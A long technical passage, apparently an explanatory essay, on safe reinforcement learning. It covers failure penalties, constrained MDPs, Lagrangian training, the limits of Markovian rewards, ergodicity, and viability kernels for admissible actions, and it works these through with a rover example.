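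The shape of the penalty also matters. Some methods penalise the amount by which a policy exceeds a limit on expected cost. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, a very small violation incurs almost no penalty, so the agent usually gains by exceeding the limit slightly, however large the penalty coefficient is. A penalty proportional to the excess avoids this under suitable conditions. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the P3O algorithm has a guarantee of this kind, but its practical version relies on estimates from samples.

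Research on self-driving cars shows how these pressures can lead designers to choose penalties that are far too small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated, for each published reward function it examined, the crash rate at which driving and refusing to drive have equal value. Even under the function with the lowest such rate, driving would be better than refusing to drive for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. With a realistic penalty, however, a car that still crashes often early in training can earn the most reward by not driving at all. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This approach suits a simulator better than a public road, because the learner has less incentive to avoid crashes while the penalty is small.

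## Constraints, and what a reward cannot express

A penalty puts failure and reward on one scale, so the designer has to work out how much reward offsets a failure. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead sets a limit on failure, and the agent maximizes reward within that limit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to cover an explosion that could kill people. The designer also can't tell from a penalty how likely an explosion is under the resulting policy.

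### Three kinds of limit

A constrained MDP has a reward r and one or more costs c₁, c₂, …, each with a limit b₁, b₂, …. The agent solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ bᵢ for every i

Eitan Altman's book of 1999 is the standard reference. The limits apply to whole policies, so every action can remain available in every state.

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over runs. If the limit is 1, a policy meets it when 99 runs in 100 have zero cost and the other has a cost of 100.

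A limit on the probability of failure is a special case. Geibel and Wysotzki assign a single undiscounted cost of 1 to a run that ends in a failure state. The total cost of a run is then 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of failure. With discounting, the expected cost would also depend on when the failure happens. Suppose the rover surveys 21 times, then descends and slides into Crater. At γ = 0.9 the discounted cost is 0.9²², or just under 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 on discounted cost would allow a plan that is certain to destroy the rover.

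The strictest kind of constraint must hold with probability 1, as in "the rover never enters Crater", so safe runs can't make up for one that violates it.

### A coin toss on Ridge

Suppose the rover starts on Ridge and the designer allows a failure probability of at most 0.5. The best plan tosses a fair coin once. On heads the rover descends and earns 30, and on tails it surveys forever and earns 20. The plan is worth 25, and half of all runs end in Crater. No allowed plan does better. A run that ends in Crater is worth at most 30 and any other run at most 20, so a plan with failure probability f is worth at most 20 + 10f.

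An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Here, a rover that never randomises either certainly crashes or certainly survives, so within the limit it can earn only 20. The rover also has to remember how the coin landed. If it used the same probabilities on every visit to Ridge, any chance of descending would eventually lead to a crash, unless the rover sometimes retired to Base for good. Retiring lowers the return so much that no memoryless plan within the limit is worth more than 20.

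This is consistent with the theorem, explained in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), that memoryless policies are enough in a constrained MDP if they may randomise. The theorem assumes that the reward and the costs share one discount factor, but the rover's designer discounts reward at 0.9 and doesn't discount failure at all. With a shared discount factor, expected discounted totals depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less, and a memoryless policy can reproduce those frequencies.

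The best policy can also depend on where runs start. In an example from the same post, an agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second measure, which must average at least 0 across runs. Starting on the right gives 1 on both, and staying on the left gives 0 on both. If 60 per cent of runs start on the left, the agent should move right in two thirds of those. If 75 per cent do, it should move in only one third, and if all do, it should never move. Similarly, if a designer limits a car's average risk, easy trips on empty roads may let the car drive dangerously in town and still meet the limit.

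When the model is known, a linear program finds the best randomised policy. Its variables are the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair, and the limits are linear in them. Some designers would prefer a deterministic policy, so that they don't have to tell a customer that the outcome was decided at random. But the post proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every large problem.

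### Removed actions and remaining allowances

The designer can enforce a requirement that the rover never enter Crater by removing actions, so the policy needs neither randomization nor memory. In each state of the viability kernel, the designer removes every action that has any chance of leaving the kernel. A policy that uses only the remaining actions stays in the kernel and never fails. If a policy uses a removed action in a state it can reach, its failure probability is above zero, because it may land in a state from which no policy is certain to avoid failure. For the rover, the designer needs to remove only "descend" on Ridge.

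Enforcing a budget requires more information than the original state holds. Suppose the rover again has a winch to bring it back from Slope, but the cable lasts only three hauls. "Descend" is then admissible on Ridge if at least one haul remains. This rule can't be written as a single set A(Ridge), so the designer has to split Ridge into four states, one for each number of hauls left, and remove "descend" only from the state with none left. At γ = 0.9, Ridge is worth 20 with no hauls left, 46.2 with one, 67.4 with two and 84.6 with three. More generally, the state becomes a pair (s, b), where b is the remaining allowance, and an action that uses an amount c reduces b by c. The action is admissible only if the agent can then keep its later use within what remains.

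The agent must also track how much failure probability it is still allowed. The rover starts with a limit of 0.5. After the toss, the limit becomes 1 on heads and 0 on tails, which still averages 0.5. If the rover instead reset the limit to 0.5 at every step, it would toss again after each tails and eventually crash with probability 1.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Many learning algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty, but adjust its size during training. The agent maximises

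expected reward − λ × (expected cost − b)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost and updates λ with a step size α:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α × (measured cost − b) }

The penalty λ rises if the cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, use this rule and cap λ.

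For the rover, descending is worth 30 − λ and surveying is worth 20. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the agent finds its best response between updates. At first it descends in every run, so the failure rate is 1 and λ rises by 0.5 per update. After 20 updates λ reaches 10, and surveying becomes as good as descending. If each update uses 100 runs, 2,000 runs have ended in Crater by then. From that point the agent alternates between always surveying and always descending. Its average failure rate is 0.5, but each policy it uses either breaks the limit or earns only 20.

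The algorithm allows these violations because λ rises only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real ridge. Zhang and colleagues note that two earlier algorithms, which converge under suitable conditions, can't guarantee that the agent meets its limits during training. Their method keeps each new policy close to the last and has an approximate bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit. The bound has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, which multiplies the possible excess by 10,000 at γ = 0.99. It also assumes that the current policy meets the limit, and it applies to an ideal update that the neural network only approximates.

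Starting with the right multiplier wouldn't solve the problem. At λ = 10, descending, surveying and tossing the coin all score 20 before adding the constant λb, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that any fixed λ produces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, even when every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the constraint. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of goals, including constrained MDPs, defined by convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and action. It shows that stationary rewards, which don't change over time, can't capture this class.

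Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm starts with the risk below the limit. It maximises ξ times the value, minus the failure probability, and increases the weight ξ until the risk becomes too high. For the rover, descending becomes the better choice once ξ exceeds 0.1. Because the algorithm searches only deterministic policies, it would choose surveying and would not find the coin toss. It also learns from trial runs, some of which may fail.

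### Tasks that one reward cannot rank

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a single deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, define a task more strictly, as a ranking of all policies. They argue that a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. They consider scalar Markovian rewards, which give a single number that depends only on the current state and action.

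Let J₁, …, J_k be the expected discounted totals of rewards R₁, …, R_k under a policy. A lexicographic task ranks policies by J₁, breaks ties by J₂, breaks any remaining ties by J₃, and so on. A constrained task with threshold c ranks every policy with J₁ ≥ c above every policy with J₁ < c. It ranks policies in the first group by J₂ and those in the second by J₁.

They prove that if any single reward reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k also does. The single reward must use the same states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor. So no single reward expresses a lexicographic task with at least two rewards that are neither trivial (giving every policy the same total), equivalent nor opposite. No single reward expresses a constrained task either, unless R₁ and R₂ rank policies identically, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy can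 exceed it.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a large enough penalty keeps the rover out of Crater. Suppose safety comes first and the penalty is 1,000. The optimal rover correctly surveys forever, but imperfect policies can still be ranked in the wrong order. On Ridge, one such policy returns to Base and stays there, which is safe and worth 9. Another surveys but descends with probability 0.001 at each step. It is certain to crash eventually, yet it ranks higher because its penalised value is about 11.2. A larger penalty would rank these two correctly, but a policy with an even smaller chance of descending would then be misranked in the same way.

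These tasks are hard to express because a weighted sum always trades one total against another at a fixed rate. Skalse and Abate suggest a different reason, that the best choice may depend on rewards the agent has already collected. That can't be the reason here, because randomised memoryless policies can match any expected discounted totals under a common discount factor.

Past rewards do matter for risk-sensitive tasks, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent already has. For example, an agent that values a total by its square root prefers a certain 5, which scores 2.24, to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which scores 1.66 although it averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every possible sequence of states and actions identically, their returns differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant.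 No second reward function can therefore have the square root of the first one's return as its own return. The theorem covers even sequences that the environment makes impossible, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward function may exist in a particular environment, such as one where the agent never revisits a state before the end.

### Tasks about what remains possible

A modal task depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent must keep a way back open, even if it never goes back.

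A modal reward is a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. For a rover that starts at Base, the reward could be −1 for entering a state from which Base is unreachable and 0 otherwise. The rover would then be penalized for descending unless a winch could always bring it back. An ordinary reward of −1 for "descend" would be correct only without the winch. Admissibility resembles a modal task because it also depends on what the agent can still do.

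The theorem on modal tasks has two parts. For any fixed environment, some ordinary reward gives the same ranking as the modal one. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous". Both parts follow almost directly from the definitions. The first holds because a designer can insert the known transitions into the modal reward to get an ordinary one, and the second because Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous precisely when one ordinary reward works in every environment.

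The theorem is therefore useful only if interesting modal tasks aren't vacuous. The return task isn't, given at least three states and two actions in each. Suppose one ordinary reward expressed it in every environment. Where the agent can always get back, all policies tie under the modal reward, so they must also tie under the ordinary one. In some of these environments, all actions in a state have the same effect, so they must have equal rewards. In others, the agent chooses between two states that both lead to the same next state, so those two states must have equal rewards. The ordinary reward is then the same everywhere and can't favor one policy over another.

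Skalse and Abate argue that writing a separate reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, because the designer would have to list the states from which the agent can return. This practical objection is weaker in planning, where the model is already known.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can represent everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identify the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

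They start from the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: any two distributions can be compared.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

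If preferences satisfy these four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h), and the preferred distribution over histories is the one with the higher expected utility. A designer can then set the reward for each step to the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so a suitable reward function always exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

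For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount, so the discount can vary from step to step. They prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markovian reward to express the preferences.

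Enlarging the state answers some of Skalse and Abate's objections. Suppose the state includes the total earned so far, and the reward at each step is √(new total) − √(old total). In a finite, undiscounted task that starts from 0, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so the agent is risk-averse although it still maximises an expected sum. Similarly, an agent whose state includes its remaining budget can have an ordinary reward. But Bowling and colleagues note that a reward based on the whole history needs complete memory, and a bounded agent may be unable to compute it.

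Enlarging the state doesn't help when the goal breaks one of the four axioms. A safety-first ranking breaks continuity. It ranks surveying forever first, staying at Base second, and descending last. Continuity requires some gamble between surveying and descending to be exactly as good as staying at Base. But any chance of descending makes the gamble worse than staying at Base, and without that chance the gamble is just surveying, which is better.

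A limit on failure probability violates the independence axiom. With a limit of 0.5, the designer prefers surveying to certain descent because certain descent exceeds the limit. Independence requires this preference to hold when each option is mixed equally with surveying. But the designer then prefers the descent mixture, which is the coin toss, because it meets the limit and is worth 25, while surveying mixed with itself is still surveying and is worth 20. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that such preferences aren't rational, and the dispute is then about the axioms.

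Modal tasks fall outside this framework in a different way, since Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, and a history doesn't record what else the agent could have done. A designer can add a flag to the state that shows whether the agent can return, and reward the agent for keeping it on, but someone still has to compute the flag from the transitions.

### Averages over many runs and the course of one

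An expected value averages over many possible runs, but a robot's owner may see only one. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if, with probability 1, the long-run average reward within a single run equals the average over many runs at any given step. The reward process of the rover that tosses a coin once is not ergodic. After the first few steps, the average across many rovers is 1 per step, but half of them earn 2 per step forever and the rest earn nothing.

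In the paper's opening example, a robot receives a reward of 100 for each delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The average reward per trip is about 89 on the direct route and 80 on the safe one, but a robot that always takes the direct route is eventually destroyed.

This example shows the danger of looking only one trip ahead, not that expected reward is the wrong objective. The direct route has an expected total reward of only 8,910 over the robot's whole life, while the safe route's total grows without limit. Even over 23 trips, the safe route has the higher expected total. The direct route's two averages both go to zero, so it also meets the paper's weaker definition of ergodicity, which requires them to agree only in the long run.

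A second example does separate the expected value from the typical run. An agent starts with 100 and can stake any fraction of its wealth on a fair coin, which adds 50 per cent to the stake or takes away 40 per cent. If it stakes everything each round, its expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round and reaches about 13,150 after 100 rounds. But a win and a loss together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 wins and 50 losses it has only about 0.5 left. If it stakes a quarter each round, the same wins and losses leave it with about 186. A longer horizon widens this gap. Agents trained with PPO also lost money in this game.

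Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree in the long run if the policy's Markov chain has a single set of states that it eventually enters and never leaves, and doesn't cycle through them at fixed intervals. The averages can also agree when this condition fails, and the result doesn't determine which average a designer should care about. One remedy they review trains the agent on changes in a transformed return. For the coin game, the logarithm of wealth is a suitable transformation. The agent still maximises an expected sum, but with a different reward. Researchers have tested the remedies only in fairly simple environments.

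### Ranking survival before performance

Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, objects to adding up rewards across runs that fail and runs that don't. After a permanent failure there is nothing left to reward, so any number assigned to later steps is the modeller's choice. For the rover, a reward of 0 in Crater gives descending a value of 30. A reward of −2 per step there would lower that value to 13.8, which is less than the value of surveying, although the terrain is the same.

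Kirk's alternative gives each plan two scores. Continuation is the list of probabilities that the plan survives beyond step 1, step 2 and so on. Performance is the expected discounted reward given that the plan never fails. Continuation takes priority, so performance matters only when comparing plans with identical survival probabilities.

The paper claims to derive this priority from three conditions. Rankings must not depend on the rewards assigned to runs that fail. Plans with the same distribution of histories given survival must rank equally. Plans with the same survival probability must be ranked by expected reward given survival. But these conditions don't imply that survival comes first. Surveying forever and tossing the rover's coin once have the same distribution of histories given survival, so the second condition requires them to rank equally, while Kirk's own ranking places surveying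 higher.

In the proof sketch, the second condition seems to apply only to plans with the same failure-time distribution. With that restriction, a rule that adds 100 times the survival probability to the performance score would satisfy all three conditions and still trade survival against reward.

Comparing survival step by step can also favour a plan that is certain to fail. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling into Crater on the first step and is safe afterwards. Descending is certain to end in Crater, but not before the second step, so it has the better chance of surviving the first step and Kirk's ranking places it higher. This contradicts the paper's claim that very large failure penalties lead to the same choices, because its penalty formula ranks the plan with the 0.1 per cent risk higher.

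Kirk acknowledges that a single score is still possible if one gives up certain regularity conditions, such as the requirement that rescaling rewards never changes a ranking. The paper correctly observes that which plans are certain to avoid failure depends only on the states, actions, transitions and failure set. Raising the descent reward from 30 to 3,000 would change the rover's optimal policy for many penalty values, but not which plans keep the rover out of Crater.

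## Computing which actions keep failure avoidable

For a finite model with known transitions, a short algorithm finds every state from which the agent can be certain of avoiding failure, and every action that keeps it in such a state. The algorithm takes as input the states, the actions available in each, the possible next states for each action, and the set of failure states. It does not use the rewards or the discount factor.

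Deleting only the actions that enter a failure state does not guarantee that failure stays avoidable. For the rover, this rule deletes "slide", which leads from Slope into Crater, but keeps "descend", which leads to Slope, because Slope is not a failure state. The rover can still drive onto Slope, where it will slide into the crater whether or not the action list contains "slide".

How much this shortcut misses depends on the system. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied simple models of running, in which the state describes how high the body rises between steps and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. Landing angles that avoided an immediate fall nearly always left the runner able to keep running without ever falling, so the shortcut would have worked well. It would work badly for a car that needs 30 metres to stop, because ten metres from a wall the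 car has not crashed but no action can prevent it from crashing.

### The fixed-point algorithm

The full algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with the set K of all states outside the failure set.
2. Delete every state in which each action has at least one possible successor outside K.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until it deletes nothing.

The states that remain form the viability kernel. In each of them, the admissible actions are the available actions whose possible successors all lie in the kernel.

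| Round | K at the start | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base, Ridge, Slope | Slope | its only action leads to Crater |
| 2 | Base, Ridge | nothing | both states have actions that stay in K |

The rover's kernel is therefore {Base, Ridge}. The admissible set is {stay, climb} at Base and {survey, return} on Ridge. "Descend" is excluded because Slope is no longer in K.

The algorithm stops because the model has finitely many states and every round except the last deletes at least one. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a running time on the order of the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

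Stopping the algorithm early is unsafe because, after n rounds, K contains exactly the states from which the agent can be sure of avoiding failure for the next n steps, but not necessarily for longer. If Slope were 20 segments long, the algorithm would delete the lowest segment in round 1 and the highest in round 20. A planner that stopped after ten rounds would still list "descend" as admissible.

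The final K is also the largest viability domain, where a viability domain is a set of non-failure states in which every state has an action that is certain to keep the agent in the set. Suppose the algorithm deleted states from some viability domain D, and consider the first round in which it did so. At the start of that round, K still contained all of D, so every state in D had an action with all its successors in K, and the algorithm would not delete any of them. The final K therefore contains every viability domain, and it is one itself.

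These ideas come from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within given limits. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), following Aubin, describes the kernel as the union of all viability domains. The rover's non-empty viability domains are {Base}, {Ridge} and {Base, Ridge}, so its kernel is {Base, Ridge}. The theory allows limits on actions as well as states, so a designer can rule out particular state-action pairs before the first round.

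### States with no actions left

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) arrives at the same sets by deleting actions instead of states. The method infers which sets of prohibited state-action pairs would explain an expert's behaviour. Prohibiting a state removes all its actions, so an agent that arrived there would have no valid move. The method therefore also prohibits every action that leads to such an "empty" state. This can empty further states, so the step is repeated until nothing changes.

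For the rover, prohibiting Crater empties its action set, which rules out "slide". That leaves Slope with no actions, which rules out "descend". Ridge still has "survey" and "return", so the process ends.

An empty action set does no harm if the agent starts in the kernel and the model is right, because the agent never reaches a state that has one. A programmer still has to handle this case, since the rover might start on Slope or a gust of wind might push it there. Gymnasium's sampling function returns the first action in the list when the mask is all zeros, which is an arbitrary choice. A better fallback is to restore the available actions and take the one that minimizes the chance of failure, or at least delays it.

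Scobee and Sastry's rule for deleting actions assumes deterministic transitions. Their appendix suggests a way to handle random transitions, but it is suitable only for analysing recorded behaviour. Suppose "descend" reaches Slope with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the rover on Ridge. They assume that demonstrators hand over only the runs that respected the prohibitions, so every recorded descent ends on Ridge. Their adjusted model therefore drops the transition to Slope and rescales the rest, so that "descend" always returns the rover to Ridge. This predicts the recordings correctly, but a planner that used the adjusted model to drive the rover would value repeated descents at 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300, ignoring the chance of reaching Slope. Scobee and Sastry say that the adjusted probabilities don't describe the real system.

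### Optimising over the admissible sets

Once the planner has the admissible sets, it can substitute them for A(s) and solve the ordinary Bellman equation over the kernel. The solution maximises reward subject to a failure probability of zero. As the previous section explained, a policy that starts in the kernel has zero failure probability exactly when it uses only admissible actions in every state it can reach. The constrained problem and the reduced MDP therefore allow the same policies and have the same values, 20 at Ridge and 18 at Base.

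Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, express the same separation as a sum. Their barrier function B(s, a) is 0 if some policy can be certain of avoiding all damage after action a, and −∞ otherwise. It satisfies its own Bellman equation:

B(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′) ]

D is 1 if the step causes damage and 0 if it doesn't, so the logarithm is either −∞ or 0. For the rover, "slide" causes damage and scores −∞. "Descend" causes no damage itself, but it leads to Slope, where even the best action scores −∞, so "descend" does too. The other four actions at Base and on Ridge score 0. Castellano and colleagues prove that the value of any policy under the constraint is its ordinary value plus its barrier value, so the planner can compute the barrier without knowing the rewards.

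The barrier acts as an infinite, undiscounted penalty, which avoids the difficulties of choosing a finite one. Delay doesn't shrink it, and neither does a small probability of failure, since 0.0001 × −∞ is still −∞. However, every policy that can fail gets the same score, whether it fails once in a million runs or every time.

Changing the rewards never changes an admissible set, but installing a winch does, because it adds a transition from Slope back to Ridge. When the planner reruns the algorithm with the winch installed, the algorithm deletes no states, "descend" becomes admissible, and only "slide" is excluded. With the three-haul cable from the previous section, the planner runs the algorithm on pairs of a position and a number of hauls left, and the first state deleted is Slope with no hauls left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) handles limited damage in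 the same way, by making the remaining budget an extra argument of the barrier function.

Admissible sets can also make planning faster. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) describes a planner for miniature race cars that generates many short paths, discards those that leave the track and picks the one that gets furthest. The chosen path often ended in a position from which the car could no longer stay on the track. Restricting the planner to paths within the kernel solved this in the model and left fewer paths to examine. In preliminary results, the restriction cut planning time during the race by a factor of ten but required a long calculation beforehand.

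### Which outcomes are possible

The algorithm checks only whether an action can lead outside K, so it works unchanged when transitions involve chance. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that the probabilities don't matter because a run that fails does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a probability above zero. A policy with failure probability zero therefore has no failing runs, and the planner can treat chance as an opponent who always picks the worst outcome. This reasoning doesn't apply to reaching a goal. Someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability 1, even though an endless run of tails is possible.

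According to *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022), if policies in an MDP can bring the probability of failure arbitrarily close to zero, then some policy makes failure impossible. In a finite model, each state outside the kernel therefore has a minimum risk of failure above zero, whatever the policy.

To delete a risky action, a designer needs to know only that its chance of causing failure is above zero, but no amount of data can prove that the chance is exactly zero. If "descend" rarely leads to Slope, it may not do so in 1,000 trials, and a model that treats every unobserved transition as impossible could then list the action as admissible. Some statistical methods make the opposite error by giving every transition a small probability. Every action can then lead to Crater, so the algorithm deletes all the states in its first round.

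One compromise is to list several candidate models and require safety under all of them. Suppose the engineers don't know whether the winch works. If it does, "ride" takes the rover from Slope back to Ridge, and if it doesn't, the rover ends up in Crater. Pooling the successors from both models makes Slope a dead end and "descend" inadmissible. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that pooling gives the right answer as long as the agent's observations don't rule out a model. If the rover can test the winch from Ridge first, a successful test rules out the model in which it's broken, and "descend" becomes admissible. The planner then needs separate admissible sets for each combination of models that may still be true, which multiplies the work by up to 2ᵏ for k models, or about 1,000 for ten.

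### Risk that accumulates

A designer who can tolerate some risk needs the actual probabilities. Let W(s, n) be the highest probability of surviving n more steps from state s. It is 0 in every failure state and 1 in every other state when n = 0, and otherwise

W(s, n) = max over a in A(s) of Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′, n − 1)

*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) uses this kind of calculation to define a stochastic viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy keeps the system within the limits throughout with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.95. When this probability is 1, the kernel is the set that the fixed-point algorithm reaches after n rounds.

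The requirement has to apply to the whole run, because small risks add up. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent risk of failure, the probability of failing at some point in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Steps at 0.1 per cent risk each | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Keeping the total risk over 1,000 steps to 0.1 per cent requires a risk per step of about one in a million. Over an unlimited run, any constant nonzero risk per step leads to failure with probability 1.

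Deriving admissible sets from W is therefore less straightforward than deriving them from the kernel. Suppose surveying has a 0.1 per cent chance of tipping the rover onto Slope, while "return" and everything at Base are safe. The designer allows any action after which the rover could still survive with probability at least 0.95. Surveying once and then returning to Base for good has a survival probability of 0.999, so the rule allows "survey". On the next step the rover is on Ridge again and the rule allows "survey" again, although 1,000 surveys carry a 63 per cent risk of tipping the rover onto Slope. To hold the total risk to 5 per cent, the rover may survey at most 51 times before it returns to Base for good. The state must therefore include the risk already used, as in the coin-toss example.

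### Keeping many actions admissible

States in the kernel can differ in how much room for error they leave. Heim and Spröwitz compared a leg with an ordinary linear spring and a jointed leg whose stiffness changes as it bends. Both could keep running from the same set of states, but the jointed leg had a much larger set of landing angles that preserved this ability, so its controller can be less precise.

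In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues connect this room for error with the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading probability over several actions. The entropy of a policy π in state s is −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is largest when all the actions it uses are equally likely. A safe policy can use only admissible actions, so its entropy in s is at most the logarithm of their number, which is 1.39 for four actions, 1.10 for three and 0 for one. An agent that maximises reward plus α times discounted entropy, where α is called the temperature, therefore receives a smaller bonus in states with few admissible actions. It also tends to avoid states that lead to them, though less strongly the further away they are.

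Their argument for why this should protect against disturbances is informal. If noise replaces the chosen action with another, a state with few inadmissible actions leaves fewer ways to go wrong. They tested the idea by training agents without noise, removing the agents' own randomness and then adding random disturbances to each action. One task was to balance a pendulum while leaning as close as possible to an angle of 40 degrees, at which the motor is too weak to hold it. The other was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. The table gives the share of test episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs, with disturbances of up to half the maximum action:

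| Temperature | Pendulum, disturbed | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 89% | 83% |

The undisturbed pendulum never failed at any of these temperatures. The gains came with lower performance, because agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright and hopped more slowly. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to stand still. In a gridworld with a cliff, an agent that maximised entropy alone preferred the far corner to the goal when it started on the left. The hopper results varied a good deal between training runs, and at a temperature of 1.0 the hopper sometimes fell without being disturbed, so a higher temperature doesn't always help.

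The bonus also weakens the effect of a failure penalty. When the temperature rises from 1 to 2, an agent goes from picking an action valued 10 below the best about once for every 22,000 times it picks the best one to about once for every 148. A designer who doubles the temperature must roughly double the penalty to keep failures as rare as before.

Counting admissible actions along the agent's path would be a worse measure of safety than entropy. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a riskier route scores as high as a safer one only because it has an extra action leading to a state with few options. Entropy avoids this error because an agent earns the bonus for an action only by sometimes taking it. But entropy still depends on action labels rather than distinct outcomes. If a programmer gives "stay" seven names, the policy can earn a bonus of up to 1.95 per step at a temperature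 of 1 without having any real choice.

### Errors in the model and the failure set

The kernel is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. A missing transition can make a dangerous action look admissible, while a spurious one can only rule out actions unnecessarily. Even with a good model, approximating a continuous system with a finite grid may produce a kernel that contains unsafe states, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out. Liniger and Lygeros dealt with this by treating the grid error as an opponent's move. Their cars drove more safely with the resulting smaller kernel, but lap times rose slightly. The guarantee still assumes that the car behaves as the model predicts.

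Errors in the failure set have similar effects. Listing a dead end as a failure changes nothing, since the algorithm would have deleted it anyway. Listing Ridge as a failure, perhaps as a margin of safety, shrinks the kernel to Base and cuts the value there from 18 to 10. Leaving out a real failure is worse, because the algorithm protects the agent only from the failures listed. If the designer forgets that the rover can run out of power, a plan that drains its battery on Ridge counts as safe.

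Inferring the failure set from human behaviour doesn't fully solve this problem. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and their method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room. But it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. In a simulated test, it failed to find a prohibited diagonal move because the agents would rarely have chosen that move anyway. The method can detect a prohibition only if the prohibition changes behaviour, so it may miss a danger that a new agent with different goals would run into.

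### When the kernel is small or empty

Ruling out every possible failure can leave few admissible actions. Suppose surveying has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the rover onto Slope. "Survey" is then inadmissible, the rover's best plan is to stay at Base, and the value at Base falls from 18 to 10. If "return" carries the same risk, Ridge has no admissible action, so "climb" is also inadmissible and "stay" is the only action left.

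If a rockfall can also destroy the rover at Base, the kernel is empty. In a finite model, every policy then eventually fails with probability 1, because whatever the agent does, its chance of failing within a certain fixed number of steps never drops below some positive minimum. No choice of actions can meet the original requirement, so the designer has to relax it.

One option is to leave very unlikely events out of the model. This restores a kernel, but its guarantee holds only if those events don't happen. Another option is to limit the length of the mission and compare survival probabilities. If a rockfall has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Base on each step, a rover that stays there for 10,000 steps has a 1 per cent risk of destruction. A rover that descends is certain to be lost within two steps of leaving Ridge. The fixed-point algorithm rejects both plans because the kernel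 is empty, whereas W measures how much safer it is to stay at Base.

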